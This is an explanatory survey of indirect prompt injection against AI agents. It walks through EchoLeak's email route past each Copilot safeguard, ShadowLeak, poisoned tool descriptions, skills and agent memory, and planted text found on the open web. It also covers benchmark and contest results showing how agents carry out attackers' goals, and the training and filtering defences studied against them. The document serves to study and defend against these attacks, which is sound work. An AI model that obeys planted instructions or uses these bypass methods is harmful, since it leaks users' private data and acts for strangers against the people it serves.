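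He lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found leaks of this kind, beginning with ChatGPT in April 2023. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. This does not make the model harder to fool, so the other harms in the table remain possible. It also does not protect users who combine tools from different suppliers, since they can create a new route themselves.

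### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their mail, files and chats. Outsiders can't query it, but they can email the employees. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, used email to make Copilot leak data. The flaw is catalogued as CVE-2025-32711.

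The researchers wrote one long email with sections on ordinary office topics such as onboarding and leave. Copilot looks for text relevant to the user's question, so it was more likely to retrieve an email that covered many topics. When an employee asked about one of them, Copilot added the email to the model's context alongside internal documents. The email's instructions led the model to put the most sensitive information it could find there into the web address of an image in its answer. The browser loaded the image automatically, which sent the information to the researchers' server.

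Microsoft had several safeguards in place, and Ravia explains how the email got past each one:

| Safeguard | Gap |
|---|---|
| A classifier that looks for planted instructions | The email addressed its human recipient and never mentioned AI |
| A filter that removes outside links from answers | The filter missed less common ways of writing a link |
| A browser rule that allows images only from approved sites | An approved Microsoft Teams service would fetch any address given to it |
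| References to the sources of an answer | The email told its recipient not to refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons |

Copilot could not send mail, but the attack needed no tool call with a side effect because the data left through Copilot's answer. A defence that only blocks harmful tool calls would not have stopped it. Ravia compares the email to a program with few privileges that uses a "suid binary". A suid binary is a Unix program that runs with its owner's privileges, whoever starts it, so it is a potential confused deputy.

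Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May, so customers didn't have to do anything, and the advisory followed on 11 June. Microsoft reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw against customers. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, 2026).

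It is debatable whether EchoLeak was, as Reddy and Gujral claim, the first known case in which prompt injection caused a concrete data leak in a production system. The leak was a controlled demonstration and, as Willison (2025) wrote on the day of the disclosure, similar attacks had already turned up in a dozen products. EchoLeak was new in that the victim only had to ask Copilot an ordinary question. In earlier attacks, Ravia argues, the user had to point the assistant at the malicious text, or the attacker could extract only very limited data.

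*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when connected to a user's Gmail. Hidden text in an email made the agent look for sensitive data in the inbox and visit a web address that included that data. The researchers reported that the attack worked every time in their controlled tests. The request came from OpenAI's servers rather than the user's browser, so it might not appear in the network records of the user's employer.

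### Ways in besides mail and web pages

A stranger's email can affect the assistant only if it turns up in a search, but the runtime puts tool descriptions into the context at the start of every run. If the calendar company's description of `create_event` said that every event needs an extra guest for synchronisation, the assistant might invite that guest to all of the user's meetings. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, warns that attackers can place instructions in tools as well as in data, and that an attack may need no input from the user. A manipulated description can also make the model prefer one tool to another, which gives a dishonest supplier access to data that would otherwise go to a competitor's tool.

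Installed skills are even more dangerous because they consist of instructions the model is meant to follow, so an attacker doesn't have to trick the model into treating data as an instruction. A model trained to ignore every instruction in its tool results would still follow a malicious skill, and any scripts packaged with the skill may run with the user's permissions.

Anyone on GitHub can file an issue, which is a public report of a bug or a request, against a public project. Willison describes an attack through GitHub's official Model Context Protocol server, which lets an agent read such issues, read the user's private repositories and propose changes in public. That server alone had all three parts of the trifecta, so an instruction in a public issue could make the agent copy private material into a public proposal.

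In the tests by Choi and colleagues, the forged comment from a maintainer entered by the same route, and the stranger's command then ran with the user's permissions. In April 2026, Pillar Security disclosed a prompt-injection chain in Google's coding tool Antigravity, according to infosecge's *Indirect Prompt Injection Goes Live-Fire* (2026).

Agents can also pass planted text to each other. Suppose the office assistant consists of two agents, one that summarises mail and one that manages the calendar. If a stranger's instruction survives in the summary, the second agent receives it from a partner whose messages it is supposed to act on, and nothing shows that a stranger wrote it. Gibney mentions in *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* that the security company Forcepoint has shown that mail systems with several agents can be manipulated. His own test in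 August 2026 used a single unprotected agent that summarised mail, and hidden text in an email took control of the summary in every run.

### Planted text that outlasts the session

Many agents keep notes between sessions, such as a user's preferences, and the runtime adds the relevant ones to the context of later runs. Suppose a stranger's email leads the assistant to note that Dana's invitations should always go to an additional address. The note remains even if the email is deleted, so the assistant may add the address to an invitation next month, in a conversation that contains no untrusted mail.

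In *From Storage to Steering*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly such notes affect later tool calls. They tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with 36 tools from each of two popular frameworks for building agents. Each tool came in a safe version and a risky one, and the agent's instructions favoured the safe version. They had the agent store a preference for the risky version, cleared the conversation so that only the memory remained, then gave the agent an ordinary task.

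With a planted note in memory, the agents used the risky tool in 97% to 100% of trials. They never used it when the memory was empty or held only harmless notes. Other planted notes made them do required steps in the wrong order, such as making a transfer before the audit, in 53% to 69% of trials. The effect lasted for more than 30 rounds of conversation. When the researchers corrected an agent in the chat, it went back to the risky tool as soon as a later task retrieved the note. Adding 100 harmless notes to the memory only reduced the rate to between 92% and 100%.

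This result is partly unsurprising because an agent is supposed to follow stored preferences. The standard instructions also included a sentence giving these preferences priority, although the rate stayed at 94% or higher without it. It's more troubling that the agents used the risky tools even though the tools' descriptions marked them as harmful. The attackers in the study planted the note by talking to the agent, so the results don't show how often text in a stranger's email would be saved to memory.

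Getting the note stored may be the harder part of the attack. When a program summarised the conversation before saving it, the planted preference survived in only 61% to 64% of cases, but it worked every time it survived. Xu and colleagues also tried storing the developer's rules separately from the user's preferences and telling the agent that the rules take priority. The result depended on the model and the framework. With one framework, the rate of risky tool use fell to 3% for Claude and 8% for GPT-5 mini. With the other, it was 58% for Claude, 6% for GPT-5 mini and still 100% for Gemini.

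Memory also makes it harder to check for the lethal trifecta. An assistant might read mail on Monday, when it can't send data, and save a few details as notes. On Tuesday, it might have `send_mail` available. Neither session has all three elements, but the two together do, so a developer has to consider all sessions that share a memory.

### Planted text on the open web

Researchers carried out most of these attacks. To find out what others are doing, Google searched several monthly snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive, each containing two to three billion web pages. It looked for phrases typical of prompt injection, used its Gemini model to assess whether each text was out of place on its page, and had people check the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, because articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases.

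The planted texts that remained included pranks, requests to add something to a summary, advertising, and attempts to keep AI programs away. A small number were meant to steal data or delete files, and many of those looked like experiments by individual site owners. Google saw no significant use of the advanced techniques researchers published in 2025. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no absolute numbers.

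In the same week of April 2026, Forcepoint published ten examples from live websites, which Sewani describes in detail in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. One contained instructions for a $5,000 PayPal payment, another was meant to extract a secret access key, and a third was a command to delete what may have been a backup folder. Others were closer to jokes, such as a request for a poem about corn. Sewani concludes that attackers are actively using the technique, but he doesn't show that any agent followed the instructions, and Forcepoint sells protection against such attacks. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compared the two reports and noted that neither team had found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

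Sewani does see signs of organised tools, because several sites used the same wording. A larger study suggests that shared wording is normal even among site owners with no criminal purpose. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl's October 2025 archive and found planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight in a million. Site operators had written 81% of these instructions on their own sites. The researchers added cases from two other search services, for a total of about 15,400 instructions, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of them.

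The largest group of these instructions, almost 8,500, was meant to make an AI program produce nonsense. About 4,100 were meant to protect personal information or copyrighted text, and 3,100 to expose automated visitors. Only 13 were meant to steal data, and 157 to get a command executed. Khodayari and colleagues then asked 13 models to summarise pages with planted instructions. The highest compliance rate was 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, the rate was about 1% or less.

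*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a fraudulent advertisement for "military glasses". Its page contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the ad, using invisible text, several languages and various encodings. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working against an ad-checking system in use.

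The low numbers of planted instructions found on the open web are only partly reassuring. Google, Forcepoint, and Khodayari and colleagues searched for typical phrases. Such searches can miss text like the EchoLeak email, which read like a request to a colleague, or a forged sender's name, which contains no instruction. Searches of public pages also can't find text in private mailboxes, calendar invitations or company documents, where an attacker can choose a particular victim.

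## How often do these attacks succeed?

Researchers use tests to measure how often an agent acts on planted text, since web searches can only count such texts. They usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of test scenarios in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal within a stated number of attempts. Published rates range from 0% to almost 100%, and the rate against the same defence can be about 1% in one test and above 95% in another. Much of the difference comes from how hard the attackers try.

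### How a test works

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, introduced a design that many later studies have used, including the data-injection tests by Choi and colleagues. Applied to the office assistant, one test case would have five parts:

1. A user task, such as sorting out the meeting with Dana's team, with a simulated mailbox, calendar and address book.
2. A planted goal, such as forwarding the user's latest mail to an outside address.
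3. A place for the attacker's text that an outsider could write to and the agent will read, such as the body of an email that mentions Dana.
4. A success check, which looks for the forwarded mail after the run.
5. A separate check of useful work, which looks for the right entry in the calendar.

Both checks are ordinary programs. Debenedetti and colleagues decided against a language model as the judge because text that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

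AgentDojo has four simulated settings and pairs every user task with every planted goal in the same setting. The first version had 629 pairs: 40 × 6 for office work, 21 × 5 for chat, 20 × 7 for travel and 16 × 9 for banking. The number has since grown to more than 900, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026).

An assistant that refuses every request has an attack success rate of 0%, so the rate means little without a measure of useful work. AgentDojo therefore reports three figures: the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack, the share of attacked cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects, and the share of attacked cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. A low attack success rate can also mean that the model is weak. In AgentDojo's first results,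 more capable models were easier to attack, perhaps because weaker ones often accepted the planted instruction but then failed to carry it out.

GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, carried out the attacker's goal in 45.8% of cases when the attacker used the same text every time. The rate was 47.7% when the text correctly named the user and the model, and about 23% when either name was wrong. Attacks in the chat setting, where outsiders wrote much of what the agent read, succeeded 92% of the time. One travel goal, which required the agent to book an expensive hotel and email the user's personal data, never succeeded. An average over all cases therefore depends heavily on which goals the test includes.

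### Why fixed texts stopped working

Debenedetti and colleagues warned from the start that it is easy to build a defence against any particular attack text, so they designed AgentDojo to let other researchers add new attacks. Many later studies used the original texts anyway. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that such static attacks no longer worked on leading models by mid-2025. The 0.2% that Choi and colleagues measured for GPT-5.2 is consistent with this. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* described the common robustness tests as saturated, meaning that the company's latest models do so well on them that the tests reveal little.

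One likely reason is that the texts were public. Researchers chose them because they worked on the models of the time, and developers could then train new models and filters on the same or similar examples. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, warn that this leads to overfitting, in which a defence learns to handle known examples but gets no better at resisting unfamiliar ones.

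Models have also learned which actions are dangerous. Many of AgentDojo's planted goals are obviously harmful, such as sending a security code to a stranger. A model may refuse to do that even if it has mistaken the planted text for an instruction, and the test still counts that as a successful defence. It's unclear how much each of these explanations contributed.

### Attacks that adapt to the defence

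In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks. Ten were designed at least partly to stop prompt injection, and two mainly to stop jailbreaks. Most of the original studies had reported attack success rates near zero.

The researchers mostly used an automated search to attack agents. A language model writes variants of a planted text, a program tries them on the defended agent and scores the results, and the model rewrites the most promising ones. This continues until a text works or the budget runs out.

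Two of the defences rely only on the wording of the prompt. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Attack success rates were as low as 1% with AgentDojo's fixed texts but rose above 95% for both defences with the search. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist planted instructions, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. The search also succeeded in more than 90% of cases against three of four filters and in 71% against the fourth.

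More than 500 people took part in an online competition and found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. On a selected set of scenarios, the participants succeeded in 100% and the search in 69%. However, a scenario counted as a success for the participants if any one of them solved it, so this compares a single program with a large crowd.

The test conditions favoured the attackers. For example, when the program attacked a filter, it received the filter's confidence score after each try. The researchers also didn't limit computing power, because they wanted to know only whether the defences could be broken. They used different tests for different defences, so the success rates can't be used to rank the defences. But the jump from 1% to 95% on the same benchmark shows that the original figure depended more on the attack texts than on the defence.

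Later results show a similar gap. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes agents built on small, specially trained models that fell for less than 0.5% of off-the-shelf attacks. Attackers who rewrote their texts about 250 times succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks the researchers had picked as weak spots. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports an attack success rate of 0.00% for Claude Code in a commissioned test with 72 scenarios. A security researcher's targeted attack then succeeded about 60% to 80% of the time on a small sample.

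### A public competition

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a larger contest, which the security company Gray Swan organised with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded in 8,648 (3.2%). The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

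The contest had 41 scenarios with tool-using assistants, coding agents and agents that operate a computer through its screen. In most of them, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave the user a final answer that didn't reveal it. In one, the planted text had to make the agent mark an email about an urgent deadline as read and omit that email from its summary.

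These rates are the share of attempts that succeeded. Counted by scenario, the attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 rises from 0.5% to 35%, because participants succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, they succeeded at least once in all 37.

Some of the rules made the attacks easier than they would be in real use. Participants saw the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which tool call to trigger. Most of the models also ran with their reasoning mode off. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard the results as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is in a single turn, not as an estimate of how often attacks happen.

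Other rules lowered the rate. Beginners' first tries counted as attempts. A success counted only if the participant submitted it for judging, and participants submitted about a quarter of all attempts. They also had to hide the attack, which excluded many cases in which the agent had taken the harmful action.

The number of successful attacks is a poor guide to the number of weaknesses. One participant's template accounts for 63 nearly identical attacks, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Help Net Security describes one automated tool that found 7,132 working attacks and another that found 4,282, but the researchers who compared the tools suspect that many of the attacks were rewordings of a few tricks.

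### Agents that search for attacks

By autumn 2026, leading models also resisted most of the attacks from this contest. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind report success rates below 1% for recent Gemini models and some Claude models, citing Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). This figure comes from replaying texts that people wrote to attack older models, so it doesn't show how often people would succeed if they attacked the new models directly.

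Kurakin and colleagues tested whether an automated attacker could still succeed. They built 100 synthetic scenarios, each with two unrelated sets of tools. The user's request needs only one set, and the attacker tries to make the agent call a tool from the other. For example, a user books a tutoring session, and the attacker succeeds if text planted in the booking tool's result makes the agent record a particular blood pressure and heart rate in a health app.

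The attacker is a group of 16 agents in eight teams. Each agent can test up to 20 texts on the target model, so the group has up to 320 attempts per scenario. The agents post notes on a shared board and can look up the best texts found so far. Each attempt scores 0.4 if the target model calls the right tool, and correct arguments earn the rest, so the agents can tell when they are getting closer. An attack succeeds only if the call matches the goal almost exactly.

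With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, the share of scenarios in which each model resisted every attempt was as follows:

| Model under attack | First 150 attempts | All 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

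The last three are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Attacks on them succeeded in 99 of 100 scenarios, while attacks on Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 34.

The attacker's ability made a large difference. The three Flash models failed against Gemini 4 Argon in every scenario within 150 attempts, but Argon succeeded against itself in 13 scenarios. Averaged over all seven targets, resistance was 42% against the weakest attacker and 23% against the strongest. Most of this drop came from using Argon as the attacker, since the three Flash models were about equally good at attacking. The results are also noisy. For instance, the resistance of Gemini 3.6 Flash to attacks by Gemini 3.8 Flash was 11% in one comparison and 17% in another.

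Kurakin and colleagues suggest that models with better general hacking skills are better at prompt injection. Their evidence is weak. GLM-5.3 scored 54% on a test of such skills and Kimi K3 scored 32%, yet they were about equally good at prompt injection. The pattern depends mainly on Argon, which was best at both.

### How far the results carry over

The planted goals in this study were harmless, so the 34% doesn't mean that Gemini 4 Argon would leak a password in a third of cases. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless goals to measure whether a model follows instructions from a tool result, without the model's knowledge of what is dangerous affecting the measurement. They also argue that an attacker could combine several harmless calls into a harmful sequence, but they didn't test this.

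The main test also left out the defences that Google runs outside its models, so it measures the models alone and not the products people use. A smaller experiment kept those defences switched on for Gemini 3.6 Flash and used 80 AgentDojo scenarios, whose goals are mostly harmful. With GLM-5.3 as the attacker and 25 attempts per scenario, the method succeeded in 6 of the 80, or 7.5%. In the main test, with harmless goals, no outside defences and up to 150 attempts, the same attacker succeeded against the same model in about 89% of scenarios. Because the goals, defences and number of attempts all changed together, the experiment can't show which mattered most.

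Google makes Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model in the table, and the study didn't test any models from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the ranking doesn't show that Argon is the most resistant model available. The study's main finding, that even this model can be fooled, is more convincing because it is unfavourable to Google. The attacking Gemini models also ran without safety classifiers, so an outsider who rents the same model may find that it refuses to help with attacks.

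Attacks with harmful goals, such as data theft and ransomware, can also succeed against the newest models, according to PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* benchmark. The company claims successful attacks on models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor is a security company, so it benefits from results that show a need for protection.

### What developers and outside testers report

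Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, includes results from a Gray Swan test. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes these figures for an attacker with up to 15 attempts:

| Model | Attack success within 15 attempts |
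|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

Newer models have come out since, and Gray Swan also publishes its own results. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports attack success rates within 15 attempts of 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon, with slightly higher rates for Anthropic's models. Two open-weight models had the highest rates. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had a rate of 94.3%, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

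Gray Swan keeps the test items in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* private so that developers can't train on them, which avoids one weakness of AgentDojo. The attacks come from the company's public competitions. The 2.3% for Argon is compatible with the 34% found by Kurakin and colleagues, because their attackers had about 20 times as many attempts and wrote new texts for each scenario. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and controls the findings, though it also works with AI developers.

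OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). These scores can't be added to the table above because they come from a different test.

Attack success rates for the same model can also vary widely between settings. VentureBeat, citing the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, reports that an attack on a restricted coding agent failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its screen, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt. Within 200 attempts, 78.6% succeeded without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them.

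The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 worked in 129 browser scenarios. This doesn't rule out a low success rate. Even if the scenarios were a random sample, a true rate of 2.3% would produce no successes about 5% of the time. Future attackers may also try something the scenarios don't cover.

### Why the number of attempts matters

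If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 0.5%, this gives:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 39.4% |
| 200 | 63.3% |

An agent that resists 99.5% of single attempts is therefore more likely than not to fail at least once in 200 attempts. If a success rate is reported without the number of attempts, readers can't tell whether it belongs in the first row or the last.

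In practice, attempts are not independent, so the success rate over repeated attempts has to be measured as well as calculated. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that model had a success rate of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If attempts were independent, the 4.7% rate would imply 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100.

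The formula's estimate is too high because some scenarios, like some ordinary tasks, are much harder than others. The contest described by Dziemian and colleagues shows the same effect. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, or roughly 324 per scenario if spread evenly. If every attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, attacks would have succeeded at least once in about 80% of the scenarios, but they did so in only 35%. An uneven spread of attempts may explain part of this gap.

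An attacker who learns from failures can have the opposite effect, because later attempts are better than earlier ones. In the study by Kurakin and colleagues, Gemini 4 Argon lost 13 scenarios in the first 150 attempts and another 21 in the remaining 170. A test that stopped at 150 would have missed those later losses. Reusing strategies that had worked before also helped the attacker. When Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash without stored strategies, Flash resisted 150 attempts in 35% of scenarios. That fell to 5% when Argon could add each new successful strategy to a shared collection and use it in later scenarios.

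### Tries and feedback in real attacks

A stranger who emails the office assistant's user gets much less information than these test programs. The stranger usually can't see whether the assistant opened the message, what else was in its context or how close it came to following the instruction. If nothing arrives at the outside address, the instruction may have failed, or the assistant may never have read the email. Sending 200 versions to one person would be conspicuous, and the user or the mail provider might block the sender after the first few.

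In tests, attacks succeed more often when the attacker knows more about the target or gets feedback from it. In AgentDojo, a wrong guess at the user's name roughly halved the success rate against GPT-4o. In one experiment by Kurakin and colleagues, letting the attacker read the target's written reasoning lowered the resistance of Gemini 3.8 Flash from 73% to 61%, and that of Gemini 4 Argon from 100% to 92%. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes accounting for what an attacker doesn't know by testing each planted text on a varied set of conversations, so that it can't be fitted to just one.

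Attackers can practise on their own copy of the assistant, set up with an invented mailbox. They can try hundreds of texts there, watch every tool call, and send the victim only the best one. That single attempt may be far more likely to succeed than an average attempt, which succeeds 0.5% of the time.

When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again, but many failed. The 44 attacks in the repeat test that had originally worked on Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models, at rates of 44% to 81%. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which model the victim uses therefore does best to practise on a resistant one.

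An attacker can send the same text to thousands of people. Many of the recipients' assistants may run on the same model, so a text that works on one would be more likely to work on the others. Most texts might then fail almost everywhere, while an occasional one works on a large share of the assistants.

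## How well do input filtering and model training work?

Someone can intervene at several points before the office assistant acts on a stranger's email. The runtime can clean the email, mark it as untrusted, repeat the user's request after it, or have a detector inspect it. The model's developer can train the model to ignore instructions in such text, and a program can check the model's output. Most of these measures work well against fixed attack texts but much less well against attackers who adapt, although training has recently narrowed the gap.

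### Cleaning the text

An email or web page can contain text that people can't see, such as white letters on a white background. Fortune (2025) describes such hidden commands as a risk for AI browsers. A program can discard everything a mail reader wouldn't display, along with scripts, comments and images that load from outside. The user loses little, because they would never have seen the hidden text. This filtering should stop attacks like the one in Gibney's test, where hidden text took over an email summary, as long as the program recognises how the text is hidden.

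Attackers can respond by writing in plain view, as in EchoLeak, or by using images. OpenAI's attack model GPT-Red produced a realistic image of a coffee receipt printed with a web address for stealing data.

A more thorough way to clean the text is to have another model paraphrase all of it, in the hope that the attack depends on exact wording. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested this and seven other defences on Google's Gemini 2.0. In the test, the user's passport number appears earlier in the conversation, and the user asks for a summary of a calendar invitation from a stranger. The attack succeeds if the model writes the number into the description of the shared event. Three automated methods were used to search for text that would make it do so. Paraphrasing helped only marginally, perhaps because the paraphrased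 text still contains the attacker's request.

### Marking the text and repeating the request

In spotlighting, the runtime puts special markers throughout the untrusted text, and the developer instructs the model not to follow anything written between them. Spotlighting was only marginally successful in the Gemini tests too, and the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues almost always got past it. The markers show where Dana's email begins and ends, but the defence still depends on the model following the developer's instruction.

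A developer can also repeat the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the model reads the request last. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used this measure in all its AgentDojo tests. Without any security training, Qwen3.6-27B still carried out the attacker's goal in 26.9% of cases with fixed attack texts and in 81.3% when the attacker had up to 800 attempts.

The position of a defensive instruction matters a good deal. Explaining prompt injection to Gemini before it read the invitation did little, but a warning after the invitation cut the success rate of one adaptive attack from 100% to 10.8%. The warning told the model not to reveal the user's private information, which the attacker in this test was trying to obtain. It wouldn't stop a stranger from moving a meeting, and it could stop the user from sending a passport number to a travel agent. Shi and colleagues suspect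 that the warning is overfitted to their simple test.

### Detectors and false alarms

A detector checks whether a text contains an attack. The simplest kind looks for known phrases. Another measures perplexity, which is how improbable a sequence of words is according to a language model. A perplexity filter can catch the strings of odd characters that some attack programs produce, but not an instruction in fluent English. When Shi and colleagues set such a filter to flag 1% of harmless texts, their best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time.

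Other detectors use a language model as a judge. One design gives the model only the user's request and the agent's response, and prompts it to assess whether the response makes sense. The attacker's text is absent, so it can't mislead the judge directly. Detectors of this type had middling results on Gemini, and tests by Choi and colleagues showed that they also tend to miss planted facts.

A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would stop 100 harmless documents a day in an office whose assistants read 10,000 of them. If the assistants also read ten documents containing attacks and the detector caught nine, only 8% of its 109 alarms would be real. Khodayari and colleagues found planted instructions on about eight in a million pages on the open web. If attacks were that rare, this detector would raise about 1,250 false alarms for each real one, even if it caught every attack.

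False alarms are a bigger problem for an agent that reads many documents in one run than for a chatbot. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 such documents is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. If the runtime withholds the flagged document, the assistant may miss the email in which Dana names the day. If it asks the user each time, the user will probably start approving everything. A stricter threshold with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would reduce the 100 daily alarms to 10, but the detector would then miss more attacks.

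### Training a model to rank instructions

Training changes the model itself, so it doesn't make each run more expensive. One approach teaches the model to follow the instruction hierarchy, known as the chain of command in OpenAI's *Model Spec*. In an agent, tool results have the lowest rank in this hierarchy. Developers create conversations in which a low-ranking message conflicts with a high-ranking one, and reward the model for obeying the high-ranking one. For example, the system message contains a secret number that the model must never reveal, and a later message tries to extract it. An ordinary program then checks whether the number appears in the model's answer.

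The model still has to recognise which source each sentence came from. In an attack that OpenAI calls a fake chain of thought, planted text imitates the model's own reasoning, and the model carries on as if it had already decided to act. GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had trained to follow the hierarchy, resisted only 5.2% of these attacks in a test where the attacker wrote to it directly.

### Preference training

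*SecAlign* (2024) trains a model on pairs of answers, one good and one bad. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, describe and improve the method. One training example might come about like this:

1. The user asks for a recipe, and the untrusted data names the dish, an omelette.
2. A program adds an unrelated question to the data, such as one about the origins of yoga.
3. The good answer is the recipe. The bad answer is a history of yoga.
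4. Training makes the good answer more likely and the bad one less likely.

The quantity that training minimises is

loss = −log σ(β × (G − B)), where

G = log [p(good | attacked input) ÷ p₀(good | attacked input)] and

B = log [p(bad | attacked input) ÷ p₀(bad | attacked input)].

Here p is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, p₀ is the same probability for the original model, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the good answer gains probability relative to the bad one. The constant β controls how close the model in training stays to the original, and staying close is meant to preserve the original's abilities.

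SecAlign reduced successful attacks but made agents nearly useless. Its training examples always put the planted instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whichever instruction came last. In an agent's context, that is often the user's request. Asked to read a file and adjust a rent payment, one model trained this way returned nothing. Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the planted instructions at the beginning. It also has the original model write the example answers, so that training doesn't push the model towards another model's style.

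The results for Llama 3.3 70B were as follows:

| Measure | Original | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo tasks completed without an attack | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| Web tasks completed without an attack | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% |
| AgentDojo attacks that succeeded, fixed texts | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Attacks computed from the model's internals that succeeded | 98.1% | 53.8% | 47.1% |

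SecAlign's 0% means little because that model completed almost no tasks. Llama's rise in completed tasks from 59.8% to 84.5% is unusual. The original model often failed to produce a working tool call or got stuck in a loop, and the training fixed both problems, though the researchers can't explain why. On Qwen3.6-27B, the share of completed tasks fell slightly, from 89.7% to 87.6%.

A model that ignores instructions in data might become worse at reading text that contains them. Chen and colleagues tested this by asking models to paraphrase commands without carrying them out. Meta-SecAlign succeeded in 78.9% of cases and the original Llama in 19.8%. But paraphrasing a command is easier than deciding whether to act on one, as the assistant must when Dana asks it to invite Priya.

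### Training on stronger attacks

Meta-SecAlign trains on simple planted questions, whereas adversarial training uses attacks that a program has made as effective as possible. Google trained Gemini 2.5 this way. Shi and colleagues generated conversations involving many tools and kinds of private data, used attack programs to write texts that fooled the model, and produced a correct response to each. They then trained the model on those responses and also used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good behaviour. The model's general abilities did not noticeably decline.

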